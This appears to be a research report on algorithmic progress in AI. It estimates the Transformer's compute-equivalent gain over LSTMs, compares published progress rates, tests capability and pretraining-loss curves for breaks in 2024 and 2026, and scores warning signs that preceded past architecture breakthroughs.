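A change of this size is unsurprising when the evidence comes from such small models. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the LSTM runs in the original version used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusions extended to 10²³. The scale dependence might itself change with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their total could vary, one test gave a range of 485× to 35,860× and another gave 17× to 2.16 million×. Given these ranges, 352× is a plausible central figure, not a measurement. The 29× gain is much better supported because it lies within the range the experiments covered.

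Even the starting point is a little uncertain. Using individual training runs instead of the fitted curves, the small-scale gain is 5.9×, not 7.9×.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to train Transformers at different sizes but have published little on how to scale LSTMs. To limit this disadvantage, Gundlach and colleagues put equal effort into choosing step sizes for both designs. They used one LSTM layer because it beat two at both the smallest and largest sizes they tried. They also removed dropout, which older LSTMs relied on when training text was scarce. This lowered the loss of one test model from 6.5 to 5.9, so copying an old recipe unchanged would have overstated the Transformer's advantage.

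They still acknowledge that some "golden" combination of settings could reduce the gap. Plain gradient descent, for example, looked much worse than Adam for training Transformers until a 2025 study found settings that made it nearly as good. If better tuning raised the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to 0.075, the extrapolated gain would grow about 9-fold instead of 25-fold over five tenfold increases in compute.

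Other choices favour the LSTM. The models process only 128 word pieces at a time, and the Transformer's advantage is usually larger on longer texts. The figure used for 2023 compute, about 10²² FLOP, comes from a trend line for notable models, but the largest training runs used far more. Earlier work on speech also found that LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small scales and less efficient at large ones. There is good evidence that the gain grows with compute, but poor evidence of how quickly.

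### The same history as smooth progress

A well-known estimate for the same period is very different. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues collected over 200 published results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law with a term for the calendar year, which let the same amount of text or number of weights become steadily more useful over time. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% range of 2 to 22 months.

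Extending that trend gives the often-quoted total of 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as a figure for 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated it for 2014 to 2023. At the same rate, the total for the eleven years from 2012 would be about 200,000×. The two estimates for the full period therefore differ by a factor of about 60, rather than the 6.5 obtained by comparing the headline totals.

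Ho and colleagues call their extrapolation naive and note that their data contain no gain as large as 10,000×. They also warn that some improvements may help only at large scale. Their main formula gives every architecture the same exponents, so if the Transformer's advantage grew as labs used more compute, much of that growth would appear in the formula as progress over time. They tried versions in which the exponents could change over time, and these fitted the data almost as well. We can't tell from the published results whether there was a steady stream of small improvements or one big improvement that grew with compute.

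The same formula gives the Transformer a gain of only 9.6× (range 4.3× to 34.5×), equivalent to nearly two years of progress. Some later work, including by Gundlach and colleagues, attributes a figure of about 60× to Ho and colleagues, but they were quoting a 2020 comparison by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. That comparison found that a 2017 Transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a 2014 translation system.

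Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, describes a different problem, which is that labs choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small trials. Some labs have better methods than others in the same year. If those labs also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the gains from their methods to the data, and the estimate of progress is too low. But a lab with very good methods might use less data because it needs less, and then the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

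Some evidence suggests that the estimated rate of progress was too high. In controlled experiments, the exponent for data was about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. The rate is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too large. Whitfill offers this comparison only as a first pass, since the two sets of models differed in many other ways.

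A ninefold error in the rate is much worse than a ninefold error in the total. Nine years at one-ninth of the rate produce the same gain as one year at the original rate, so the 22,000× gain would shrink to about 3×. Anson Ho has since called Whitfill's argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal", though he still thinks total software progress is fast. His best guess is about 10× a year, with a range of 2× to 50×, but that includes gains from better data and post-training.

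Measuring abilities instead of loss hasn't settled whether progress shifts the curve or changes its slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests and allows for both possibilities, but there were too few comparable leading models trained with very different amounts of compute to decide between them.

### Estimates from published training costs

Sanderson and colleagues estimate the Transformer's gain at 20× to 50×, based on the training compute reported in the original 2017 paper. Both ends of this range compare the Transformer with an ensemble, which uses a lot of extra compute to improve a score slightly. The gain over the best single French translation system is at least 5×. This is arguably the fairest figure for what changed in June 2017, because that system was a leading one at the time rather than a plain LSTM.

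Sanderson and colleagues also divided improvements into "compute-independent" ones, which help at every scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly at large scale. They tested several of these improvements in language models with about 50 million and 110 million weights.

| Improvement | Their label | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
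| Rotary position signals | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The last two changes, which reduce the computation attention needs for long texts or large models, were harmful at the smaller size and nearly neutral at the larger one. That fits compute dependence, but neither passed 1.0, so the experiment didn't show that they become useful. The combined gain from the "independent" changes fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, and it would soon disappear if that continued. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and each run stopped after 50,000 of the about 600,000 steps in full training. The results are still a good reason not to assume that an improvement found in small models will carry over to large ones.

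Josephson, who worked on the same study, estimates in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that perhaps 99% of past gains were compute-dependent. The share would be lower on a log scale. In the study's own estimates for the Transformer, sparse attention, mixture of experts, rotary signals and layer normalisation, the first three account for 86% to 89% of the total when measured that way.

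### Mixture of experts

Gundlach and colleagues may have missed a second large scale-dependent gain. They treat mixture of experts as worth about 2× at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute. The gain is 7× at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. The larger gain is at the lower compute level, so the studies disagree about its size.

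Replacing 2× with 7× would raise the revised total from 3,360× to about 11,800× and lower the Transformer's share from 72% to 63%. With 20×, the total would be 33,600×. This correction alone could close much of the gap with Ho and colleagues. It would also mean that a change that kept the Transformer had saved as much compute as some breakthroughs do.

Forethought also uses the original version's figures to separate the effect of new algorithms from that of growing compute. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency relative to the LSTM rose 21,400-fold along the historical path of compute (doubling about every 7 months), but only 155-fold at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP (doubling about every 13 months). Most of the gain at fixed compute still came from the switch to the Transformer, and anyone who didn't increase their compute after that switch saw very little further improvement.

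### How much came from data

None of these figures properly separates architecture from data. In a September 2026 experiment, researchers tried to separate them by pairing model recipes (architecture, optimizer and training settings) with text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on these combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Newer data brought a gain of 12.0×, compared with 3.7× from newer recipes.

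That is 1.51× a year from data and 1.24× a year from recipes. Changing both together gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44×. As in the ablations, improvements yield less in combination than the product of their separate gains.

The researchers had several reservations about their own result:

- Careful filtering may help small models most, because large ones have room to learn from poor text as well.
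- Many changes to recipes allow stable training at large scale or on long texts, which small runs can't show.
- The questions resemble the educational text that newer collections favour, and a test of programming might have ranked the collections differently.
- They tuned few settings other than the step size, so the true uncertainty is larger than their error bars.

Every recipe in the experiment was also a Transformer, from GPT-2 to a 2025 open model. The 3.7× therefore measures refinement within one architecture. That makes it a useful estimate of progress between breakthroughs, but not evidence that architectures generally matter less than data.

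Scale dependence can't explain all progress either. Anson Ho notes that models improved over the year before his 2026 essay without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than an architecture whose advantage grows with scale.

### Five kinds of progress in language models

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) sorts improvements in language models into five kinds. Published rates differ so much partly because different estimates include different kinds.

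| Kind of progress | Examples | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning method | Architectures, optimizers, ways of splitting text | The Transformer, then less than 10× from 2018 to early 2026 |
| Longer inputs | Forms of attention that need less memory | Probably very important, but hard to measure |
| Fitting the hardware | FlashAttention, less precise arithmetic | Perhaps 3× to 20× on a given setup, with a ceiling |
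| Data | Expert-written text, filtering, text from stronger models | Important, size unknown |
| New abilities | Human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | Not measurable as efficiency |

Byrnes uses the breakdown to question a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress runs at about 4× a year. If that meant an improvement of 3,000× or more over seven years, the core learning method could account for only a small part of it. Byrnes suspects that some gains have been counted twice. For example, when a lab buys more chips, the chips may at first run less efficiently together. If engineers then restore the old efficiency, a calculation that already counts the extra chips shouldn't also count their work as algorithmic progress.

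As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, the core learning method 5, tailoring training to the hardware 2.5, and better data 8. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them because they were plausible and did not measure them. He also says he has no experience of training language models. Still, his guess of roughly 30% a year for the core method is close to the 24% a year that the September 2026 experiment found for recipes.

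### Converting a gain into years of progress

A compute-equivalent gain converts easily into AI Impacts' measure, years of earlier progress. For a gain G and a trend that improves efficiency r-fold each year, the number of years is

$$\text{years}=\frac{\ln G}{\ln r}$$

The Transformer's 77× gain can be converted into years of progress by dividing its natural logarithm, 4.34, by the natural logarithm of the yearly rate. At 3× a year, close to the rate from Ho and colleagues, the divisor is 1.10, so the gain equals about 4 years of progress. At 2.1× a year, the average in the revised work of Gundlach and colleagues, it equals about 6 years, and at 1.24× a year, the rate for model recipes, about 20.

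| Gain | At 3× a year | At 2.1× a year | At 1.24× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× (best single French system, 2017) | 1.5 years | 2.2 years | 7.5 years |
| 7.9× (small experiments) | 1.9 years | 2.8 years | 9.6 years |
| 77× (fitted curves, beyond the LSTM runs) | 4.0 years | 5.9 years | 20 years |
| 352× (extrapolated to 2023 compute) | 5.3 years | 7.9 years | 27 years |

The Transformer passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity in two of the twelve cells and falls short in the other ten.

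The two faster rates are poor baselines because both include the Transformer's gain. Removing the 352× from the revised total of 3,360× leaves 9.5× over eleven years, or 1.23× a year. This nearly matches the rate for recipes, which makes the slow baseline more believable. But most of the progress behind both slow rates came after 2017, and the Transformer's gain should be compared with progress in the years before. Ho and colleagues tried to estimate a rate from models other than Transformers, but the range they got was so wide that it included efficiency getting worse.

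The largest gain in the table, 352×, is also a poor measure of suddenness, because nobody saved that much in 2017. The saving grew over the following years as labs trained larger models, and a user in 2023 got most of it from the extra compute. A better measure of the jump at the time of the switch is the gain over the best rival at 2017 compute, which was somewhere between 5× and about 77×. At the slow baseline, that range equals 7.5 to 20 years of progress. The Transformer can therefore be called a continuation of the trend if the old method is taken to be the leading translation systems of 2017, or a discontinuity if it is taken to be a plain LSTM.

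## Checking progress curves for sudden breaks

Scores on tests of AI ability began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, and the most likely cause was a new way of training models, not a new architecture. In 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster than before, and the company has not disclosed why. A break in a curve is good evidence that something changed, but outsiders usually can't tell whether the cause was a new architecture without information that labs keep private.

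### Fitting one line and then two

The analyst first chooses a measure and a starting date, preferably before anyone looks at the curve. The analyst then fits one straight line to all the points, splits the data at some date, and fits separate lines to the earlier and later points. If progress changed pace at that date, the two lines should fit much better than the single line.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, even on random noise, and trying many split dates makes a lucky fit more likely. One common correction is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each extra number in the fit:

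$$\text{BIC}=n\ln\left(\frac{S}{n}\right)+p\ln n$$

n is the number of points, S is the sum of the squared errors, and p is the number of fitted parameters. A single line has two parameters, a height and a slope, while two separate lines have five, including the split date. A lower BIC is better. By convention, a difference of less than two means very little and one of more than ten is strong evidence. A stricter check is to fit each version without the latest points and compare how well they predict those points.

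### The 2024 acceleration in capability scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, so it can be used to compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024.

Epoch's table of scores has enough detail to try the test by hand. Between December 2021 and November 2025, 17 models set a new record. The split comes just after GPT-4 Turbo, in April 2024.

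| | Records from December 2021 | Records from March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 17 | 14 |
| Points a year before the split | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| Points a year after the split | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| BIC, one line | 50.5 | 43.6 |
| BIC, two lines | 49.8 | 23.4 |

With all 17 models, progress became 1.9 times faster, which matches Epoch's figure, but the data only barely favor two lines over one. Without the three oldest models, the speed-up is fourfold and the evidence for a break is very strong. Those three scores are also among the least certain. The range for Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, is 82 to 110. The recent pace of about 15 points a year is fairly certain, so the size of the break is uncertain mostly because it is unclear how good the models of 2021 and 2022 were.

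Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the acceleration much more thoroughly. It used four measures:

- The ECI, starting with GPT-3.5 in March 2022.
- The logarithm of the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that the model completes half the time.
- An index that Epoch built from several mathematics tests.
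- An index built from WeirdML, which asks models to write code for unusual machine learning problems.

For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve: a single straight line, a line with one possible break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that allowed growth to speed up gradually. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions of later results, then added one more observation and repeated. It had chosen in advance to use the average error over the following six months as its main score.

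Epoch also prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only record-setting models, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best score day by day, because a lab that releases models more often can otherwise seem to progress faster. Epoch then left out single observations or short blocks of data to see whether a different curve would fit best.

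The conclusions held across all four versions. The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had all accelerated, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several gradually accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the data support a speed-up more strongly than a sharp break on a particular date.

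WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, unlike the work labs have recently trained them for. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break. The measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress in fields such as law or history may not have sped up as much.

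### Problems with the scale and with mixing labs

The time horizon also accelerated by 40% in October 2024, but its scale is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If models improved at a steady pace, their progress would seem to speed up when they entered the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down when they left it.

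This probably doesn't explain the 2024 acceleration. METR originally estimated time horizons of about 5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and about 39 minutes for o1 (December 2024), OpenAI's first full reasoning model. Leading models were therefore in the easy stretch for most of the period before the break, which would have made the earlier pace look faster than it was and the acceleration look smaller.

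A curve of record scores also combines results from different companies. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun that year, argues that the 2024 break in the ECI was an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled and Anthropic then took the lead. On this account, each lab sped up once, rather than the industry's best score accelerating twice. The data for single labs are sparse, but this possibility is a good reason to plot each lab separately before looking for a cause.

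### Why reasoning models don't count as a new architecture

A lab can use reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model without changing the network's design. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, made its R1 model by training the network behind its earlier V3 model this way. The weights of both are public, so anyone can confirm that the two models have the same design.

Epoch points out that, within a few months of each other, labs began using more reinforcement learning, models began producing long chains of reasoning, and developers began using more compute for each answer. The curves don't show how much each change contributed, but none of the changes requires a new architecture. OpenAI doesn't publish the designs of its leading networks, so it could also have changed some details of them. Even so, DeepSeek's models show that a lab could build a reasoning model without a new design.

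The largest well-documented acceleration in recent AI capability therefore does not count as an architecture breakthrough under the displacement test. A forecaster who treated every bend in the ECI as a breakthrough would have wrongly counted one in 2024.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements of pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase. He wanted to make loss a shared measure for safety standards.

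Two days later, METR published a two-line fit in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). In the fit, which excludes an unreleased internal model, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next piece of code therefore grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

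The Swedish news site Techkoll reports that METR now puts the ratio at about four to ten, depending on how the lines are fitted (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). All the points after the break come from less than a year, so one unusual model could change the slope a lot.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, followed by rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. The exception is GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, whose loss was similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. Part of the fall in loss in 2026 therefore only returned OpenAI to a level it had reached a year earlier. If the fit used only record-setting models, as many capability trends do, the slope before the break would be steeper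 and the break smaller.

### What might have produced the 2026 break

The break could partly be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this worry about the graph's shape, and that OpenAI acknowledges its held-out text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the whole pattern is an artefact.

The chart may not correct for a change in tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model predicts. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o in 2024. A larger vocabulary allows longer pieces, so the same text contains fewer of them and each one is harder to predict. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 300. The average loss is 0.50 if the passage is cut into 600 pieces and 0.56 if it is cut into 540, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. That rise would cancel about two and a half years of progress at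 the old rate. The 2024 switch could therefore have made the curve look too flat before 2026, but it could not have caused the steep fall afterward.

More compute could also have produced the break without any new design. On the invented scaling curve from the start of this report, where the removable part of the loss is 1.0 and the exponent is 0.1, a fall of 0.022 takes about 25% more compute, and a fall of 0.156 takes about 5.5 times the starting compute. A lab that raised its training compute by 25% each year and then 5.5-fold in one year would get almost exactly OpenAI's two slopes.

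In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) argues for an explanation of this kind, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem in early 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The timing fits, but OpenAI has not confirmed the explanation. gw presents it as the default that other explanations should have to improve on, not as an established fact.

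Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the older ones, extra compute would explain the break. If they lay below it, OpenAI must have become more efficient, though not necessarily through a new architecture.

Better training data would also put the new models below the old curve. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), the source of the earlier comparison of recipes and text collections, avoided judging its models by loss because they had trained on different data. The same objection applies to OpenAI's chart. A model that trains on more code will usually predict OpenAI's code better, even if it is no better at anything else. Raschka lists the share of code in the training text among the dull details that could still bring gains.

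Even plotting progress against compute could miss the contribution of architecture if, as Patel and Han argue, many design changes mainly made larger training runs possible. The new models might fall on the old curve, but at a point the old design could not have reached. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to publish the training compute, describe what changed in the data, and compare the old and new designs on the same text.

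### A break on one measure and not another

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, 2026, is a partial check on OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. The labs used different test text, so neither the levels nor the slopes are directly comparable. If both curves did steepen, an industry-wide cause becomes somewhat more likely, but it could as easily be chips or data as architecture.

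Kaplan also wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on measures such as the ECI with almost no change in loss. The clearest example is a pair of OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the two had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI released them 11 months apart, but at the pace before April 2024, 8.2 points a year, a 22-point gain would have taken 2.7 years.

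The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-5.2, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, but its ECI in Epoch's table is 137, compared with 152 for GPT-5.2.

| Period | Capability scores | OpenAI's pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2025 | Rose about twice as fast as before | Changed little, apart from GPT-4.5 |
| From February 2026 | No matching break | Fell four to ten times faster |

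The lack of a capability break in 2026 is more puzzling, because a model that predicts text much better should be more capable. METR offered a possible explanation on December 5, in a note that had less review than its usual reports. Models also differ in how much their answers improve when they write more before finishing. Both the ECI and METR's capability index let models write at length, so progress in that skill can raise scores while the loss barely moves. METR thinks the balance between progress in that skill and progress in predicting text has varied over time at OpenAI. If so, capability scores could have kept rising steadily while the main source of the gains changed from reinforcement learning to pretraining. This is only a hypothesis, and a delay between better pretraining and better test scores would look much the same for a while.

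### How a smooth curve can hide a new architecture

A lab can adopt a much better architecture without a visible break in its trend of loss over time. Suppose a new architecture has a compute-equivalent gain of four, and the lab uses it to cut costs by training its next model to the planned loss with a quarter of the planned compute. The model will fall on the old trend in a chart of loss against time, but clearly below the trend in a chart of loss against compute.

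A new design can also take over when its performance only matches the old one's. The progress curve then changes slope without jumping, and the change may be too small to notice for several years. An advantage that grows with compute, as the Transformer's seems to have done, is especially easy to mistake for steady progress.

AlexNet's jump was easier to attribute because other teams had entered older methods in the same contest, on the same photographs. Leading labs no longer publish similar comparisons, and a company that has just replaced its architecture has little commercial reason to train a large model with the old one. Without such comparisons, outsiders can't tell whether the Transformer has been replaced by looking for a break in the progress curve.

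## Testing warning signs against successes and failures

All four breakthroughs had a close precursor, but so did five of the six failed designs in the table below. Contest wins and independent replication separated successes from failures better, but the Transformer had neither at the end of 2016, about six months before it beat the best translation systems. Among the Transformer's current rivals, hybrids that combine attention with recurrent layers have the strongest evidence, though it is unclear whether their advantage grows with compute.

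### Seven signs an observer could score

A forecaster has to be able to score a sign before the outcome, by a rule that two people would apply in the same way. "The field was ready for it" fails this test, because people tend to decide that afterwards. These seven signs pass it reasonably well:

- Precursor: a published version of the design has matched, or nearly matched, the leading method on a public test.
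- Contest win: the design has come first in a contest that somebody else organised.
- Steeper slope: in runs at several sizes, its results improve faster than the leader's as compute or data grows.
- Second task: it has also done well on another task, with different data.
- Hardware fit: chips already on sale can train it efficiently.
- Replication: a group with no authors in common has found the same advantage.
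- Backing: well-known researchers have switched to it from the leading method, or investors have funded a company to build it.

The four successes are scored as of the end of the year before each demonstration. The failures never had a demonstration, so they are scored as of the end of the year in which their best-known version appeared. Scoring the successes so close to their demonstrations makes the signs look better than they are, because nobody in 2011 knew that convolutional networks would win ImageNet a year later. An observer who scored convolutional networks in 2003 would have seen fewer signs and waited nine years for the demonstration.

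### Six designs that did not take over

Alex Graves and colleagues at DeepMind published the neural Turing machine in October 2014. In tests its designers had made up themselves, the network learned to use its separate memory to copy and sort lists, including some longer than any it had seen in training. A successor answered questions about the London Underground in 2016, but networks of this kind were slow and hard to train. Part of the design survived. The neural Turing machine searched its memory by comparing a key with every entry, much as attention does.

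Capsule networks had a more famous backer, Geoffrey Hinton, who introduced the best-known version with Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst in 2017. A capsule is a small group of units that represents one part of an object, including its position and angle. A repeated "routing" step sends that information to the capsule for whichever larger part it fits best. The network got 0.25% of MNIST digits wrong, about as good as the best convolutional networks. But on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, seven capsule networks combined got 10.6% wrong, while leading convolutional networks got less than 4% wrong. Hooker later used capsules as an example of a design that existing chips handled badly.

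The other four came closer to replacing something:

- Recurrent highway networks (2016) did several steps of processing between one word and the next, and set a record at predicting text.
- The Universal Transformer (2018) passed the words through the same layer repeatedly, with more passes for harder words.
- Performer (2020) approximated attention so that its cost grew in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of the length.
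- MLP-Mixer (2021) recognised images without attention, using plain layers to mix information between patches. Its designers at Google reported that it benefited from extra training data even more than the Vision Transformer did.

A dash in the table means that nobody had published a fair comparison.

| Design and year of scoring | Precursor | Contest win | Steeper slope | Second task | Hardware fit | Replication | Backing |
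|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, 2011 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| LSTM for translation, 2013 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attention without recurrence, 2016 | Yes | No | – | No | Yes | No | No |
| Diffusion for images, 2020 | Yes | No | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neural Turing machine, 2014 | No | No | – | No | No | No | Yes |
| Recurrent highway network, 2016 | Yes | No | – | No | No | No | No |
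| Capsule network, 2017 | Yes | No | – | No | No | No | Yes |
| Universal Transformer, 2018 | Yes | No | – | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Performer, 2020 | Yes | No | – | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MLP-Mixer, 2021 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Some of these scores are debatable. Diffusion gets a "yes" for a second task because two groups had used it to generate speech by the end of 2020. The Transformer's row covers attention without recurrence, which one team had tried on one task. If the row covered attention in general, which many groups had added to LSTMs by then, it would show two more signs.

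Convolutional networks and the LSTM each had five warning signs, diffusion had four, and attention without recurrence (the Transformer) had two. A forecaster who treated four or more signs as a serious warning would have caught three of these four breakthroughs but missed the Transformer, the most important one. MLP-Mixer, which also had four signs, would have been the one false alarm.

Replication appears in three of the four successes and one of the six failures, and contest wins appear in two successes and no failures. Backing was a less reliable sign, appearing in one success and two failures. The steeper slope can hardly be tested, because nobody measured it in time for the four successes. The only early measurement in the table, for MLP-Mixer, was a false alarm.

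These counts are too small to give reliable rates. If two of four breakthroughs won a contest first, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

### From a sign to a probability

To turn a sign into a probability, a forecaster needs three numbers: the chance that a candidate will succeed before anyone looks for the sign (p), the share of breakthroughs that show the sign (s), and the share of other candidates that show it (f). Bayes' rule combines them:

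$$P(\text{breakthrough}\mid\text{sign})=\frac{p\,s}{p\,s+(1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose that 2% of serious candidates become breakthroughs, and that a warning sign appears in 90% of breakthroughs and 30% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, 20 will succeed, and 18 of those will show the sign. Of the 980 that fail, 294 will also show it. A candidate with the sign therefore has an 18 in 312 chance of succeeding, or about 6%. That is about three times the chance for candidates overall, but 94% of candidates with the sign will still fail.

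A sign that appears in few failures can be much better evidence than one that appears in many, even if it misses many breakthroughs. If 2% of candidates become breakthroughs, and a sign appears in half of those and in 2% of the other candidates, then a candidate with the sign has a 34% chance of becoming a breakthrough.

Two independent signs that each appear in 90% of successes and 30% of failures would together raise the chance of success to about 16%, and three would raise it to about 36%. But the warning signs are not independent. A design that runs well on ordinary chips is easier for other groups to replicate and to try on a second task, so three signs may be little more informative than one.

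A list of successes can only supply s. The false alarm rate, f, depends entirely on the designs that such a list leaves out.

The six failures in the table only partly solve the problem, because they are all failures that people remember. If the 2% applies to all serious new designs, f has to be estimated from all of them too, and most were never well known enough for anyone to write about their failure. A better method would be to take every new architecture from one year of a large conference, score each using only what people knew then, and check the outcomes ten years later. Nobody seems to have done this. The closest substitutes are studies in which one team tests many published improvements under the same conditions.

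### When better tuning beats a new design

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) tested the LSTM against two designs that had recently beaten it. One was the recurrent highway network, and the other was the best of thousands of recurrent cells that Google had tried in an automated search.

Melis and colleagues measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 60 means the same uncertainty as a choice among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text, the highway network had a published record of 65.4, compared with 69.0 for a slightly larger LSTM. The team then used an automatic tuner to search for each design's best settings, such as step size and dropout, which took about 1,500 trials in one case.

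| Design, 24 million weights | Penn Treebank | Wikitext-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned LSTM | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Tuned cell from automated search | 59.7 | 69.8 |
| Tuned recurrent highway network | 62.2 | 75.6 |

Tuning improved the LSTM by 10.7 points on Penn Treebank, about three times the lead that had been credited to the highway network's design. On a third test, predicting Wikipedia text one character at a time, the three designs performed almost equally well. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured the LSTM, but they thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had tuned their own design more thoroughly than the LSTM.

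This was a good test, and its result for those two designs has held up. But it appeared in July 2017, a month after the Transformer, so a reader who concluded that the LSTM was safe from new architectures would have been wrong almost immediately. The test also used small text datasets, and *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) reported that earlier attempts to apply such finely tuned recurrent models to much larger datasets had not succeeded.

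### When improvements do not transfer

By 2021 the Transformer was the leading architecture, and researchers had proposed many improvements to it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of them in one codebase and compared them with a baseline of 223 million weights. They kept the training settings fixed and, where they could, the number of weights or operations too. They tested each version on translation, summarising, answering questions and a set of language-understanding tasks.

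Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly small, such as a new function inside each layer, or made the model larger or slower. Several others that helped came from the same codebase the team was using, which suggests that some published gains depend on details of the code. To check for mistakes, the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review its versions. Six replied, and all six confirmed the versions were correct.

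With the standard settings, the Universal Transformer had a loss of 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the ordinary Transformer after the same number of steps. Fixed settings could have put an unusual design at a disadvantage, so the team tried 25 configurations. According to a later account, 23 of the 25 still did worse.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 mostly newer modifications, using models with 1.2 billion weights. Each modification already had a published result in a model with at least half a billion weights. They also trained the baseline three times with different random starting points to see how much scores vary by luck. With 19 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 62% chance that at least one useless change will look like an improvement.

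After this correction, two of the 19 modifications beat the baseline, but one of them failed to train at 3 billion weights in all three attempts. That leaves one, so publication is weak evidence that a modification improves the Transformer, at least at this size.

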